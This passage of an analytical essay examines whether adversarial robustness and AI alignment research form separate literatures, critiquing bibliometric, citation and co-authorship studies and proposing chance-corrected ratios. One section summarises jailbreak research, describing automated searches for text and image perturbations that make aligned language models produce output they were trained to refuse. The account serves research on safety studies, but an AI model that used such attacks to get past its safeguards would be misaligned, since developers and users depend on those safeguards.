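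In 2026, Corm, a newcomer to the field, announced a database that covers more of the preprints and was meant to make safety papers easier to find. Corm started with about 350 safety papers, drawn from existing lists and from asking Anthropic's model Claude, then collected about 8,000 papers that cited at least three of them. Claude read, summarised and tagged the roughly 3,000 that it confidently judged to be about safety. When it was announced, the database held nearly 4,000 papers published since 2020.

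The announcement gives no figures by topic, so it provides no robustness share to compare. One of its categories is "Adversarial robustness", which a reader complained was too broad because it lumped several kinds of jailbreak together. This suggests that jailbreak papers count as robustness there, whereas the conference team's model could have labelled some of them red-teaming.

The way Corm collected papers would also distort any study of overlap that used the database. A paper on image attacks could get in through the citation search only if it cited at least three of the starting papers. If those were mostly about alignment and language models, the search would have missed most older robustness research and found mainly robustness papers that already had citation links to alignment. Links between the two subjects would then be more common in the database than in the robustness literature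 as a whole.

The keywords that Juric and colleagues searched for favoured robustness. They searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work published from 1985 to 2019, and included AI ethics and AI policy in their definition of safety. They searched for adversarial robustness research using only the phrase "adversarial examples", but a record on value alignment had to contain "value alignment" or "alignment problem", along with both "artificial" and "ethics". This search could miss a paper on learning goals from human feedback because its authors never mentioned ethics.

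They plotted the number of papers on each topic by year without printing the totals, so their article gives no exact robustness share. But they grouped adversarial robustness with the high-volume topics and value alignment with the smaller ones. Some of that gap may come from the search terms. Their collection also drew heavily on general machine learning. The journal *Expert Systems with Applications* published 249 of the technical safety papers, more than any other source, and 929 papers had "fuzzy systems" as a keyword. Many of the researchers who wrote these papers may not have considered themselves safety researchers.

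| Count | Papers covered | What counts as safety | Robustness share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference classification | 2,328 safety papers from three conferences, 2019–2026 | Frontier AI and misalignment | 13%; 25% with red-teaming; 34% with safeguards too |
| *Whose Safety?* | Conference papers; figures for 2020 and 2025 | Includes interpretability, defence and capability control | 18%, then 60%, for a much wider group |
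| Delaney and colleagues | 80 papers from three companies, 2022–2024 | Safe AI development | 13%, including unfamiliar inputs |
| Corm | Nearly 4,000 papers since 2020 | Claude's judgement, mostly of papers that cite a starting list | None in the announcement |
| Juric and colleagues | Database searches, 1985–2019 | Technical safety, ethics and policy | Charts only |

The categories in these counts are not all independent. Delaney and colleagues based theirs partly on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Toner and Acharya's brief. Juric and colleagues used DeepMind's three-part division, as CSET did. The appearance of robustness as a branch of safety in each of these studies is therefore weak evidence that it belongs there.

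### What attacks on language models changed

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues asked whether chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests would still refuse when a user deliberately chose the worst possible input. The text attacks available at the time were too weak to give a reliable answer, and sometimes failed even when the researchers knew that a successful input existed. Models that accepted images as well as text were much easier to attack. Small changes to a picture made them produce output that developers had trained them not to give, much as such changes had fooled image classifiers a decade earlier.

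About a month later, Andy Zou and colleagues released *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used an automated search to find text that got models to comply with requests they would normally refuse. The same text often worked on commercial chatbots whose internals the researchers could not see.

Mądry and colleagues' formula still describes such an attack, but its symbols stand for different things. The input $x$ is now a prompt, and the correct answer $y$ is whatever behaviour the developers want, possibly a refusal, rather than a label such as "bus". The set of allowed changes $S$ no longer has an obvious limit, because a user can type anything. The attacker still looks for the worst case, but the standard for a correct answer now comes from alignment training, so a successful attack is a failure of that training.

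The same paper can therefore count as robustness research because of its method or as alignment research because of the behaviour it tests. An online bibliography, the *‘adversarial examples (AI)’ directory*, lists Carlini and colleagues' paper among work on fooling image models and near a paper on the fundamental limits of alignment. Delaney and colleagues cite Zou and colleagues when discussing robustness, as does *Auto-ART* (2026), a paper on automated robustness testing that also cites RobustBench, a standard benchmark for adversarial robustness. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats jailbreaks as an adversarial robustness problem and calls for better red-teaming and more adversarial training.

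Other classifiers divide the subject more finely. *The Guardrail*, a website that uses a language model to sort new safety papers, has separate areas for robustness, training on human feedback, input and output filters, and evaluations. A jailbreak paper could plausibly go into any of them. In the conference team's scheme, it could be classed as adversarial robustness, red-teaming, safeguards or alignment training, and the choice may depend on how the abstract is worded.

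These choices can noticeably change the totals even when the research is the same. If the model had labelled 100 of the alignment training papers as adversarial robustness instead, the robustness share would have risen from 13% to 17%, and the alignment training share would have fallen from 20% to 15%.

Jailbreaks also make trends over time harder to interpret. If a researcher attacked image classifiers in 2019 and chatbots in 2024, the conference team might count only the later work as safety, even though the methods were similar. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Some of that growth may come from robustness researchers who changed which systems they attacked, but the published totals do not show how much.

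### A shared topic without a shared community

Robustness and alignment researchers both study jailbreaks, but they can do so separately. Carlini, who worked on attacks on image classifiers before turning to language models, also co-wrote Zou and colleagues' paper. The two papers are therefore better evidence that robustness researchers took up a new target than that two separate groups began working together.

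Suppose a laboratory that publishes ten papers a year on adversarial images switches to jailbreaks. It keeps the same staff and outside collaborators and still cites mainly the attack literature. A topic count would record ten new papers a year on the border between robustness and alignment, but the co-authorship network would not change, and few of the new citations would be to alignment research. If the laboratory instead hired two alignment researchers and wrote the ten papers with them, the topic count would be the same, but the network would have new links.

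The conference team could verify a connection to a known safety organisation or funder for only about a quarter of the papers. A safety label is therefore a poor guide to whether a paper's authors belong to the established safety community. The team has suggested studying citation networks next, to see which groups of papers cite one another.

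## Do robustness and alignment papers form one literature or two?

Nobody has shown whether robustness and alignment papers form one literature or two. In three relevant studies, researchers compared the wording or topics of safety papers, but their results depended heavily on how they collected and sorted the papers. Citations would be better evidence, but no known study has counted the citations between robustness and alignment papers and compared the total with the number expected by chance.

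### An adversarial cluster but no alignment cluster

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) examines which risks safety researchers study and which remedies they propose. It responds to the view that AI safety is mainly about existential risk, the danger that advanced AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future.

In November 2023 they searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work. A paper matched if its title, abstract or keywords contained an AI term, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word related to a stage in a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "delete". The search found 2,666 papers. They found 117 more by tracing citations from 11 influential papers, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and papers on inverse reinforcement learning and on supervising AI systems through debate. After reading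 the candidates, they kept 383, rejecting papers that stated no clear need for safe AI or whose results applied only to one narrow use.

They then drew a graph of the terms that appeared in the titles and abstracts of at least ten papers. A line joined two terms if they appeared in the same title or abstract. The graph had four clusters, and they found a counterpart for each in older kinds of engineering.

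| Cluster of terms | Main content | Counterpart in older safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Motivations and concerns | Trust, accountability, health, effects on society | Protecting the public in aviation and medicine |
| Safe reinforcement learning | Controlling agents under constraints in uncertain settings | Control theory and systems engineering |
| Supervised learning | Accuracy, and robustness to noise and outliers | Reliability engineering |
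| Adversarial attacks and defence | Attacks on neural networks, adversarial training | Cybersecurity |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh saw the four clusters as a strong reason to treat AI safety as a natural extension of ordinary safety engineering. If they are right, research on adversarial examples belongs in AI safety whatever its authors think about existential risk, for much the same reason that research on break-ins belongs in computer security.

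The comparison with cybersecurity is good, but the graph is a weak test of the general claim. The evidence most likely to count against that claim would be a large cluster on a problem with no obvious engineering precedent, such as whether an agent that can modify itself will let people correct it. The review does include papers on that problem, under "undesirable behaviour", the rarest of its eight risk categories. But it excluded online forums, where much of the discussion of such problems takes place, and the graph also left out any term used in nine or fewer of the 383 papers. The method was therefore likely to miss the work that fits the engineering account least well.

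The search terms also favoured robustness. A paper on robust classifiers would almost certainly contain a word beginning "robust", but a paper on reward hacking might contain none of the three words, and then only the citation tracing could have found it. "Align" also matches papers on aligning images or DNA sequences, which the researchers would have had to discard. They mention "robust", "adversarial" and "attack" among the most prominent words in the abstracts, but not "align".

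The collection did include alignment research. One of its eight risks, "lack of control enforcement", covers systems whose goals do not match human preferences, along with some wider safety problems. The researchers' examples of influential work on this risk include training language models with human feedback. More papers dealt with it than with adversarial attacks, which ranked sixth of the eight. The most common risk was noise and outliers.

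A subject can have more papers than adversarial attacks and still have no cluster of its own. Papers on learning goals from feedback probably share much of their vocabulary with other reinforcement learning papers, so their terms would fall in the reinforcement learning cluster. An algorithm can easily separate adversarial papers because their vocabulary is more distinctive.

Like any topic count, the graph doesn't show who wrote the papers or whose work they cited. It also puts robustness to noise and robustness to attacks in different clusters, so separate clusters are weak evidence of separate communities.

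### Alignment clusters but no adversarial cluster

In an earlier study, *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner and colleagues (2022) started from the alignment side. They wanted to help newcomers navigate a fast-growing field whose members publish in many places. They collected 707 papers from arXiv, where researchers post papers, often before peer review, and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish and discuss their work.

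A computer comparison of the texts produced five clusters. Agent alignment covered systems that act in an environment, and tool alignment covered systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models. Alignment foundations covered theory, value alignment covered ways of learning what people want, and the fifth cluster was AI governance.

None of the five clusters was about adversarial robustness. The word "robustness" appeared only in the word cloud for the third cluster, tool alignment. The lack of a robustness cluster is a little surprising, because Kirchner and colleagues defined alignment research broadly, as the study of how to ensure that AI benefits humans. Work on preventing attacks could easily meet that definition.

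The result is less surprising given that three-quarters of the texts came from an alignment forum, where a researcher who attacked image classifiers and published at a computer vision conference would have had little reason to post. With only five clusters for 2,845 texts, a modest body of work on adversarial examples could also have been grouped under tool alignment.

The clusters also partly reflect where people published, since theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv. Kirchner and colleagues warned that texts can be similar without belonging to a shared research agenda. Their study dates from June 2022, before most jailbreak research.

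The 2022 and 2025 studies found nearly opposite results. One used a search that included the word "robust" and found an adversarial cluster but no alignment cluster. The other used a collection drawn largely from an alignment forum and found alignment clusters but no adversarial one. These results could come from two separate literatures, or from a single literature if each study sampled a different part of it. To tell which, researchers would have to collect papers on both subjects without favouring either, then examine the links between them.

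### No robustness papers between safety and ethics

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined relations between AI safety and AI ethics, rather than between robustness and alignment. AI ethics is concerned with problems such as discrimination and accountability. The study covered 3,555 papers, of which 1,775 came from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 were safety papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh gathered the safety papers by adding work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to their earlier collection.

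The researchers had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, score each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. One measured how far the paper engaged with the other field's positions, or with the tensions between the fields. The other measured how far it combined ideas from both. Scores of 3 or 4 counted as high. Papers that scored low on both scales were classed as disengaged, and they made up 95.4% of the total. Only 59 papers scored high on both, and the researchers called these "critical bridging".

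One of the researchers also labelled the papers by topic, using their titles and abstracts. The label "robustness and adversarial resilience" applied to 20.19% of the disengaged papers and to none of the 59 bridging papers. If the 59 were a random draw at the disengaged rate, about 12 would be expected to have the label, and the chance of finding none would be about two in a million. The 20.19% includes ethics papers, which seldom deal with robustness, so the rate among disengaged safety papers alone was probably higher.

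This result compares safety with ethics, so it does not measure the distance between robustness and alignment, which are both on the safety side. For example, a paper that showed how to attack a reward model and then proposed a better way to learn human preferences would closely combine robustness and alignment. It would still count as disengaged if it never discussed AI ethics.

The study does show one difference between the two subjects. The label "reward modelling and learning" applied to 25% of the bridging papers, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concluded that safety and ethics overlap most directly in value alignment, because anyone who trains a system on human preferences has to decide whose preferences to use. A researcher who defends a traffic-sign classifier against stickers has less need to decide that. Even so, robustness and alignment could relate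 to ethics very differently and still be closely linked to each other.

The same study shows that a shared topic can be misleading evidence of overlap. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list adversarial robustness and misuse among the concerns common to ethics and safety, since ethics researchers have also begun to study jailbreaks. An analyst who compared topics would therefore report an overlap, but one who looked for papers combining the two fields' arguments would find none on robustness. Robustness and alignment researchers also share an interest in jailbreaks, and they too could have a topic in common without combining their arguments.

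References can also overstate how connected two fields are. About 40% of the safety papers mentioned ethics research, but about 85% of those, or 34% of all the safety papers, did so only superficially and counted as disengaged. The proportion was similar among ethics papers that mentioned safety research. A citation database would record some of these superficial mentions as links.

The model's scores are uncertain. When the researchers scored 272 of the papers themselves, their initial agreement with the model was 0.48 on engagement and 0.38 on integration, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They then read the model's reasons for the scores they disagreed with and changed their own when convinced. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, but the revised scores were no longer independent of the model's. Still, a few misplaced papers would not explain why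 there were none where 12 were expected.

Each paper in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection received up to three topic labels, so a safety paper could have one for robustness and another for reward modelling. They did not report how many papers had both, but they released the labelled collection, so another researcher could count those papers and compare the total with the number expected by chance. This would measure overlap in subject matter, but not whether the papers' authors read one another's work.

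### Citations between clusters

In an appendix to their 2023 study of trustworthy AI, Toney and Probasco plotted the citations among their 18 clusters for each year from 2010 to 2021, using only papers that contained one of their trustworthy AI keywords. None of the clusters was about alignment, so the plot cannot show citations between alignment and robustness papers. Toner and Acharya did not publish counts of citations between their separate clusters.

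The plot is hard to interpret even for the clusters it includes. It links two clusters if there were more than four citations between them in a year, whatever their size. Some clusters held thousands of papers, and five citations between two such clusters would mean very little. Toney and Probasco suggested that dense connections might reflect the common theme of trustworthy AI. Large clusters would also produce dense connections by chance, and the plot has no baseline to separate the two explanations.

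They also listed the ten papers that the 18 clusters cited most. Five came from the main adversarial cluster, three from a cluster on explaining models' decisions, and two from one on federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. The paper by Szegedy and colleagues that introduced adversarial examples had 3,674 citations, and Mądry and colleagues' paper on robust training had 2,669. These totals include citations from a paper's own cluster, so they could come almost entirely from other researchers on adversarial attacks and do not show how widely others read the papers.

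### The ratio that would answer the question

As with co-author links, a raw count of citations means little without a chance baseline. The useful measure is the number of cross-citations observed divided by the number expected by chance. For citations from alignment papers to robustness papers, it is

$$\text{Ratio}_{A \to R} = \frac{C_{AR}}{O_A \times I_R \,/\, M}$$

$C_{AR}$ is the number of times alignment papers cite robustness papers. $O_A$ is the number of citations that alignment papers make to anything in the collection, $I_R$ is the number that robustness papers receive, and $M$ is the total number of citations in the collection. The denominator is the value of $C_{AR}$ we would expect if alignment researchers chose their references without regard to subject. A ratio of 1 means that alignment papers cite robustness papers as often as expected by chance, and a ratio of 0.5 means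 half as often.

Suppose a collection covering all of machine learning contains 100,000 citations, of which alignment papers make 2,000 and robustness papers receive 10,000. Robustness papers receive 10% of all citations, so alignment papers would cite them 200 times if they cited at random. If they actually cite them 300 times, the ratio of observed to expected citations is 1.5.

The table below gives the ratios in each direction. The last column leaves out the rest of machine learning and is calculated from only the 8,300 citations within and between the two subjects.

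| Citations | Observed | Expected, all machine learning | Ratio, all machine learning | Ratio, two subjects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment to alignment | 900 | 40 | 22.5 | 6.2 |
| Alignment to robustness | 300 | 200 | 1.5 | 0.28 |
| Robustness to alignment | 100 | 200 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Robustness to robustness | 7,000 | 1,000 | 7.0 | 1.1 |

In this example, alignment authors cite robustness papers more often than chance predicts, but robustness authors cite alignment papers only half as often as chance predicts. Adding the two directions together would give 400 citations observed and 400 expected, a ratio of 1, which would hide both results.

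The choice of collection affects the ratio even more. The same 300 citations give a ratio of 1.5 against all of machine learning and 0.28 against the two subjects alone. Both are correct, because alignment authors cite robustness more than the average machine learning author does, but when they cite something from either subject, they choose robustness far less often than its size would predict. A study that reported only one of these ratios without describing its collection could therefore make the overlap look either high or low.

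Comparing citations between the two subjects with citations within each shows more clearly whether they form one literature or two. In a single literature, alignment papers would cite robustness work about in proportion to its share of the citations, and all four ratios in the last column would be close to 1. In the invented example, alignment papers cite one another at 6.2 times the chance rate and cite robustness papers at 0.28 times the chance rate. That would be good evidence of two literatures, with more citation in one direction than in the other.

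A real study would also have to account for publication dates. A paper from 2016 cannot cite one from 2023, so a chance estimate that ignores dates will include impossible citations. If alignment research grew later than robustness research, such an estimate would make robustness authors seem to neglect work that did not yet exist. A null model that shuffles citations only among papers from the same year would correct for this.

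A few famous papers could also account for most of the links. If 200 of the 300 citations from alignment to robustness went to the paper that introduced adversarial examples, alignment authors might know little about the subject beyond its standard reference. An analyst could check this by recalculating the ratio without the most-cited papers. The analyst would also need to read a sample of the citing passages, since the study of safety and ethics found that most mentions of the other field were superficial.

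### Research missing from citation databases

Citation databases cover the two subjects unequally. Robustness researchers publish mainly at conferences and in journals, which the databases index. Alignment researchers also publish on forums and laboratory websites. CSET's databases include many arXiv preprints, but Toney and Probasco list no forum among their sources. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added preprints from laboratory websites to their 2026 collection because so much recent safety research appears outside journals and conferences. They acknowledged that they might still miss discussions on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong.

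When a citation database omits a document, it also misses the links to and from that document. Suppose an alignment researcher writes a forum post about two papers on adversarial training, and a colleague then cites the post in a conference paper. Ideas from robustness research have reached an indexed alignment paper, but because the database doesn't include the post, it records neither the post's links to the two robustness papers nor the conference paper's link to the post. If a robustness paper also cites the post, that link is lost too, and the paper appears to have no connection to alignment research.

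When a company releases a language model, its report may describe both attempts to break the model's safeguards and tests of whether the model pursues the intended goals. Such a report could cite both literatures together. If a database leaves these reports out, it will miss some of the strongest connections between the two subjects and make the gap between them look wider than it is.

How missing documents affect the ratio depends on what they cite. In the invented example, 300 of the 2,000 citations in alignment papers, or 15%, go to robustness. Suppose the database omits laboratory reports with another 1,000 citations, 400 of them to robustness. Including the reports would raise the share to 23%. If the missing documents were instead theoretical forum posts, with only 50 of their 1,000 citations going to robustness, including the posts would lower the share to 12%, even though it would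 add 50 links.

Both kinds of document are probably missing. Every omission lowers the count of links between the subjects, so a raw count will always make them look less connected than they are. The effect on a ratio is less predictable. Kirchner and colleagues found that theory was more common on the forum than on arXiv, and theoretical posts may have little reason to cite papers on attacks on neural networks. Leaving those posts out could make alignment research look closer to robustness research than it is.

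Analysts could recover some of the lost links by counting hyperlinks in forum posts as citations. People add hyperlinks more casually than references in papers, so it would be sensible to report the ratio with and without them. If robustness and alignment still looked separate with the posts and laboratory reports included, gaps in the databases would no longer be a likely explanation.

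## Do robustness and alignment researchers write papers together?

Some robustness and alignment researchers do write papers together, but no known co-authorship study treats them as separate groups and measures how often this happens. The closest is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), which mapped co-authorship in AI safety and AI ethics and concluded that those two communities work apart.

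The study's map places both robustness and alignment on the safety side, so it cannot show how closely the two are linked. But a study of robustness and alignment researchers would probably use similar methods, and several of this study's headline results look much weaker when compared with the baselines.

### From 102,329 papers to 4,564 authors

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published at 12 conference venues from 2020 to 2025. Four cover machine learning and AI in general, five cover language processing, and three specialise in ethics or safety. They searched the papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, which left 11,831. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts and keep only papers whose main topic was safety or ethics. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

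They also used the keywords to label each paper. A paper that matched only safety keywords was "pure safety", one that matched only ethics keywords was "pure ethics", and any other paper was "mixed". They labelled each author in the same way, using the keywords from all of that author's papers. Finally, they dropped everyone with only one paper, because the network would otherwise have been too sparse to analyse.

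| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,442 papers | 45% | 46% | 9% |
| 4,564 authors with at least two papers | 27% | 22% | 51% |

In the resulting network, 83.1% of co-author links joined members of the same group. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller took these figures as evidence of a deep divide that a few people bridge.

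### How far 83.1% is from chance

To test whether chance could explain the homophily of 83.1%, Roytburg and Miller compared it with the homophily of networks in which they had shuffled the labels or rewired the links. They concluded that chance was a very unlikely explanation. They did not report the randomised networks' homophily, but their other figures allow an estimate.

Of the links that involve a safety author, 73.5% join two safety authors. The equivalent figure for ethics is 68.2%. These percentages imply that 47% of all links are within safety, 36% are within ethics and 17% cross between them. The same calculation works for the second network, in which two papers are linked if they share an author.

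| | Author network | Paper network |
|---|---|---|
| Links within safety | 47% | 25% |
| Links within ethics | 36% | 46% |
| Links that cross | 17% | 29% |
| Crossing links expected by chance | 49% | 48% |
| Crossing links as a share of the chance rate | about a third | about three-fifths |

On these figures the divide is large, with authors crossing it at about a third of the rate expected from random linking. The papers are less divided, and Roytburg and Miller suggest this is because one author who works on both sides can link many papers.

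However, the way Roytburg and Miller label authors exaggerates the divide. An author counts as pure safety or pure ethics only if none of their papers match a keyword from the other field. Every paper in the collection matches at least one keyword, so a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written one together. Homophily among pure authors is therefore 100% by definition. The 17% of links that cross between the fields must involve mixed authors, whom Roytburg and Miller presumably placed on the side that matched more of their keywords. Their statement that over four in five collaborations are between authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics cannot be right under their own definitions.

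A milder version of the same problem affects mixed authors. When two people write a paper together, its keywords count towards both of their labels, which makes the labels more likely to match. Suppose Ana and Ben have each written three papers, one of them together, and a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics. Each author's label is the topic of most of their papers. If the joint paper is about safety, Ana will be labelled a safety author unless both of her other papers are about ethics, so she has a 75% chance of that label, and so does Ben. The probability that their labels match is 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, although neither prefers a topic. If they had written two of their three papers together, the probability would be 75%.

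Shuffling labels among authors destroys this effect, so the shuffled networks set too low a baseline. A fairer test would shuffle topics among papers, recompute each author's label, and then measure homophily. That baseline would probably be well above 51%, the share of within-group links expected from random linking, though how far above depends on how often the same people write together.

The share of mixed authors, those who use the vocabulary of both fields, avoids this problem. If topics were distributed among papers at random, an author with two papers would have a 59% chance of being mixed, and an author with three would have an 81% chance. The actual share among authors with two or more papers is 51%. Researchers therefore specialise more than chance would predict, which supports part of Roytburg and Miller's argument, but a share this high makes it hard to describe the two communities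 as isolated.

Some of those authors may have little interest in the other field, because one keyword is enough to make a paper mixed. The ethics list includes "misinformation", "hate speech" and "trustworthy AI", so a jailbreak paper could match one of these terms just by naming the kind of text its attack produced.

### Bridging authors

The finding that a few people connect the two communities depends on a comparison that Roytburg and Miller did print.

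| Share of safety–ethics shortest paths | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Through the top 5%, after removing 200 leading authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

Shuffling the labels assigns "safety" and "ethics" to researchers at random, yet the top 1% of authors are still on 52.9% of the paths. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the structure of the co-author network. A few researchers have so many co-authors that they lie on the shortest paths between almost any two groups. Only about five percentage points are specific to safety and ethics, and for the top 5% of authors the difference is less than two.

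According to the abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. The corresponding figure in the results, 88.1%, is for authors rather than papers, and it is 86.4% when the labels are random.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connections are fragile. They removed the best-connected authors in steps and wrote that connectivity fell at a rate that "far outpaces the decay in our null models". Their figures do not support this. After 200 removals, the share of paths through the top 5% had fallen by 37 points in the real network, 39 points with shuffled labels and 59 points with rewired links. The share through the top 1% reached zero after 100 removals in all three networks. The top 1% contains fewer than 50 people, so the removals had probably emptied the group.

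One result does suggest that prominent authors help connect the two fields. Removing the 400 best-connected authors raised homophily from 83.1% to 90.7%, which means that their links were more likely than other links to run between the fields.

### Distance between researchers

Roytburg and Miller also counted how many pairs of researchers were connected by a short chain of co-authors. Two people who have written a paper together are one step apart, and two who share a co-author are at most two steps apart.

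| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Within 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Within 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

They compared the last column with the average of the other two, which is 19.3% at five steps, and concluded that the two communities are further apart than they should be. But that average combines very different figures for safety and ethics. A safety author and an ethics author are more likely to be connected than two ethics authors are, both within five steps and within seven. At seven steps, the gap between the last column and the average is small enough to be due to chance. Safety researchers seem to be better connected, perhaps because they write in larger teams, and this raises the figure for any pair that includes one.

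Mixed pairs are the least connected at three steps, as one would expect if the fields were separate. Part of that gap is probably built into the comparison, since a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never be one step apart.

Roytburg and Miller also report that 21.5% of safety–ethics pairs would be connected within five steps if the labels were random, compared with the actual 16.9%. That baseline may be too high. If they had shuffled labels only among the pure authors, the average over all pairs would have been about 18.6%. The higher figure suggests that the shuffle also gave labels to mixed authors, who probably have more co-authors. The lower baseline would reduce the gap from 4.6 points to 1.7.

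### One label for robustness and alignment

Even with perfect baselines, these results would not show whether robustness and alignment researchers work together. The language model's instructions defined AI safety as making advanced systems robust, reliable and likely to behave as intended, and listed value alignment and robustness as examples. A paper by a robustness researcher and an alignment researcher therefore counts as a link within safety. Suppose half the safety authors study robustness, the other half study alignment, and there are 1,000 links among them. Homophily between safety and ethics would be 83.1% whether 500 of those links joined the two halves or none did.

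Roytburg and Miller use "alignment" to cover both safety and ethics, which can also mislead readers here. When they write that alignment research has split into two tracks, they mean safety and ethics, not alignment and robustness.

Dividing the safety authors into two groups would not be enough to fix the problem, because the collection probably leaves out many robustness researchers. The safety keywords include "AI robustness", "adversarial testing", "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection", but not "adversarial example", "adversarial attack" or "adversarial training". A paper on defending image classifiers could easily use only the missing terms, though it might still be included if its abstract contained a broad keyword such as "out-of-distribution" or "validation".

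Roytburg and Miller tested the keyword search on 75 known safety papers and found 91% of them. They took those papers from the same surveys as the keywords, so the test shows little about how well the search finds research that uses other terms.

The language model also had instructions to reject papers on protecting systems from traditional cybersecurity threats. This is a reasonable way to exclude ordinary network security papers, but attacks on machine learning are close to the boundary. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate* (2024) describes AI safety and AI security research as having developed "somewhat separately", and notes that some security researchers consider safety a part of security. This is the impression of people in the field rather than a measurement. If the two fields did develop somewhat separately, a filter that separates safety from security may remove some of the robustness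 researchers who are furthest from alignment.

The choice of conferences has a similar effect. Robustness researchers often work on images, but none of the 12 venues is a computer vision conference. Only 112 of the 6,442 papers come from the one venue for secure and trustworthy machine learning. The robustness researchers who remain probably work on language models or describe their work in terms of safety. They are also the most likely to have alignment researchers as co-authors, so an analyst who split the safety label in this collection would probably find more overlap than exists in robustness research as a whole.

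### How to measure the link directly

An analyst could measure collaboration between robustness and alignment researchers by labelling each co-author according to their other papers. If Ana and Dev have written a paper together, the analyst would set it aside and look at what each has written with other people. If Ana's other papers are on robustness and Dev's are on alignment, their joint paper counts as a collaboration between the two fields. Researchers who have published in both fields need a separate category.

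Some of the data already exist. Roytburg and Miller released their code and filtered papers with their 2026 conference version, though the missing robustness papers would have to be added first. The researchers who classified 55,794 conference papers released each safety paper's topic label and a link to its page on the reviewing site OpenReview. Corm's database, which he announced in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, records authors and topic tags.

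An analyst could use the conference data to compare the 584 papers on adversarial robustness and red-teaming with the 621 on alignment training and scalable oversight. The analyst would also need a baseline for the number of people who appear in both groups. If topics were distributed at random, half of the authors with two papers in this set would have one in each group, and three-quarters of those with three papers would have written on both subjects. If 40% of such authors worked on both, that would show that people specialise, even though it might look like a high degree of overlap.

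Geography could also produce a gap in co-authorship, regardless of research topic. According to ETO's *Adversarial machine learning*, organisations in China contributed to 27% of articles on that subject from 2019 to 2024, and organisations in the United States to 18%. For AI safety articles, ETO gives 12% for China and 21% for the United States. People are more likely to write papers with colleagues in their own country, so robustness and alignment researchers might seldom meet even if they wanted to work together. A null model that shuffled topics only within each country would control for this.

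Co-authorship data would still leave out other kinds of contact, such as shared funding or informal advice. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the texts of safety and ethics papers but did not study links between the communities, because they thought assessing institutional divides would require anthropological and sociological fieldwork.

### A network of 200 influential papers

*What holds AI safety together*, by a group of social science doctoral students, describes a co-authorship network with a very different shape. To find which people and institutions connect the field of AI safety, the students hand-picked 200 papers from 2015 to 2025. They started with landmark papers and added others from reading lists, forums and the records of prominent researchers. The papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

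More than 95% of the authors belonged to a single connected network. Fewer than 10% had more than one affiliation across the papers, but they made up over 60% of the authors who most often lay on the shortest paths between others. The students report an assortativity of 0.087 for institutions. Assortativity runs from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means that institutions choose partners with little regard to whether they are the same type, such as universities or companies.

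The students did not divide authors by research topic, so the result is no more informative about robustness and alignment than the safety–ethics study. A single connected network is also weak evidence of integration, because one person with co-authors in two otherwise separate groups can connect them. Papers with many authors make this more likely, and the papers averaged at least nine authors. The students gave each link in a large team less weight, but a ten-author paper still counts 15 times as much as a two-author paper.

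The selection of papers probably also overstates how often robustness and alignment researchers work together. The students wanted the papers to represent what people in the field regard as its canon. A robustness paper would be more likely to be included if alignment researchers already valued it, and its authors might then be more likely than most robustness researchers to work with them. Readers of the post objected that 200 papers was too few. One pointed out that MATS, a fellowship programme for safety researchers, had contributed to about 185 papers on its own. The students agreed that a larger and less selective collection would be an important check.

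### Organisations and funders

If robustness and alignment researchers worked for different organisations or depended on different funders, that would be indirect evidence that they form separate communities. The team behind the 2026 conference count searched each safety paper's first page and acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They then used a language model to check each match and identify which organisation had led the work.

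In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a connection to a listed organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16%. One more or fewer connected paper would change the 2019 share by 11 points, but the 2026 share is based on enough papers to be reliable. Most of the growth in safety papers at these conferences has come from researchers with no visible tie to the established safety organisations. The team estimates that it missed about 10% of affiliations, which would not change this conclusion.

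The published results do not break these connections down by topic. About 600 papers across all years had one. Nearly all of those papers could be on alignment training and oversight, or robustness could have an equal share. The team released the data for each paper, so another researcher could work out the breakdown.

The figures for individual companies show that people collaborate across organisations. Google DeepMind led 42 of the safety papers but had at least one author on 107. The classifier attributed the other 65 to another organisation, often because university researchers had led them. Some of those papers may have both robustness and alignment researchers as authors, but the totals are by organisation, so we can't tell which. The collaboration chart in the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a collection of research on the safety of transformative AI, is also organised by institution.

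### Authors who publish in both fields

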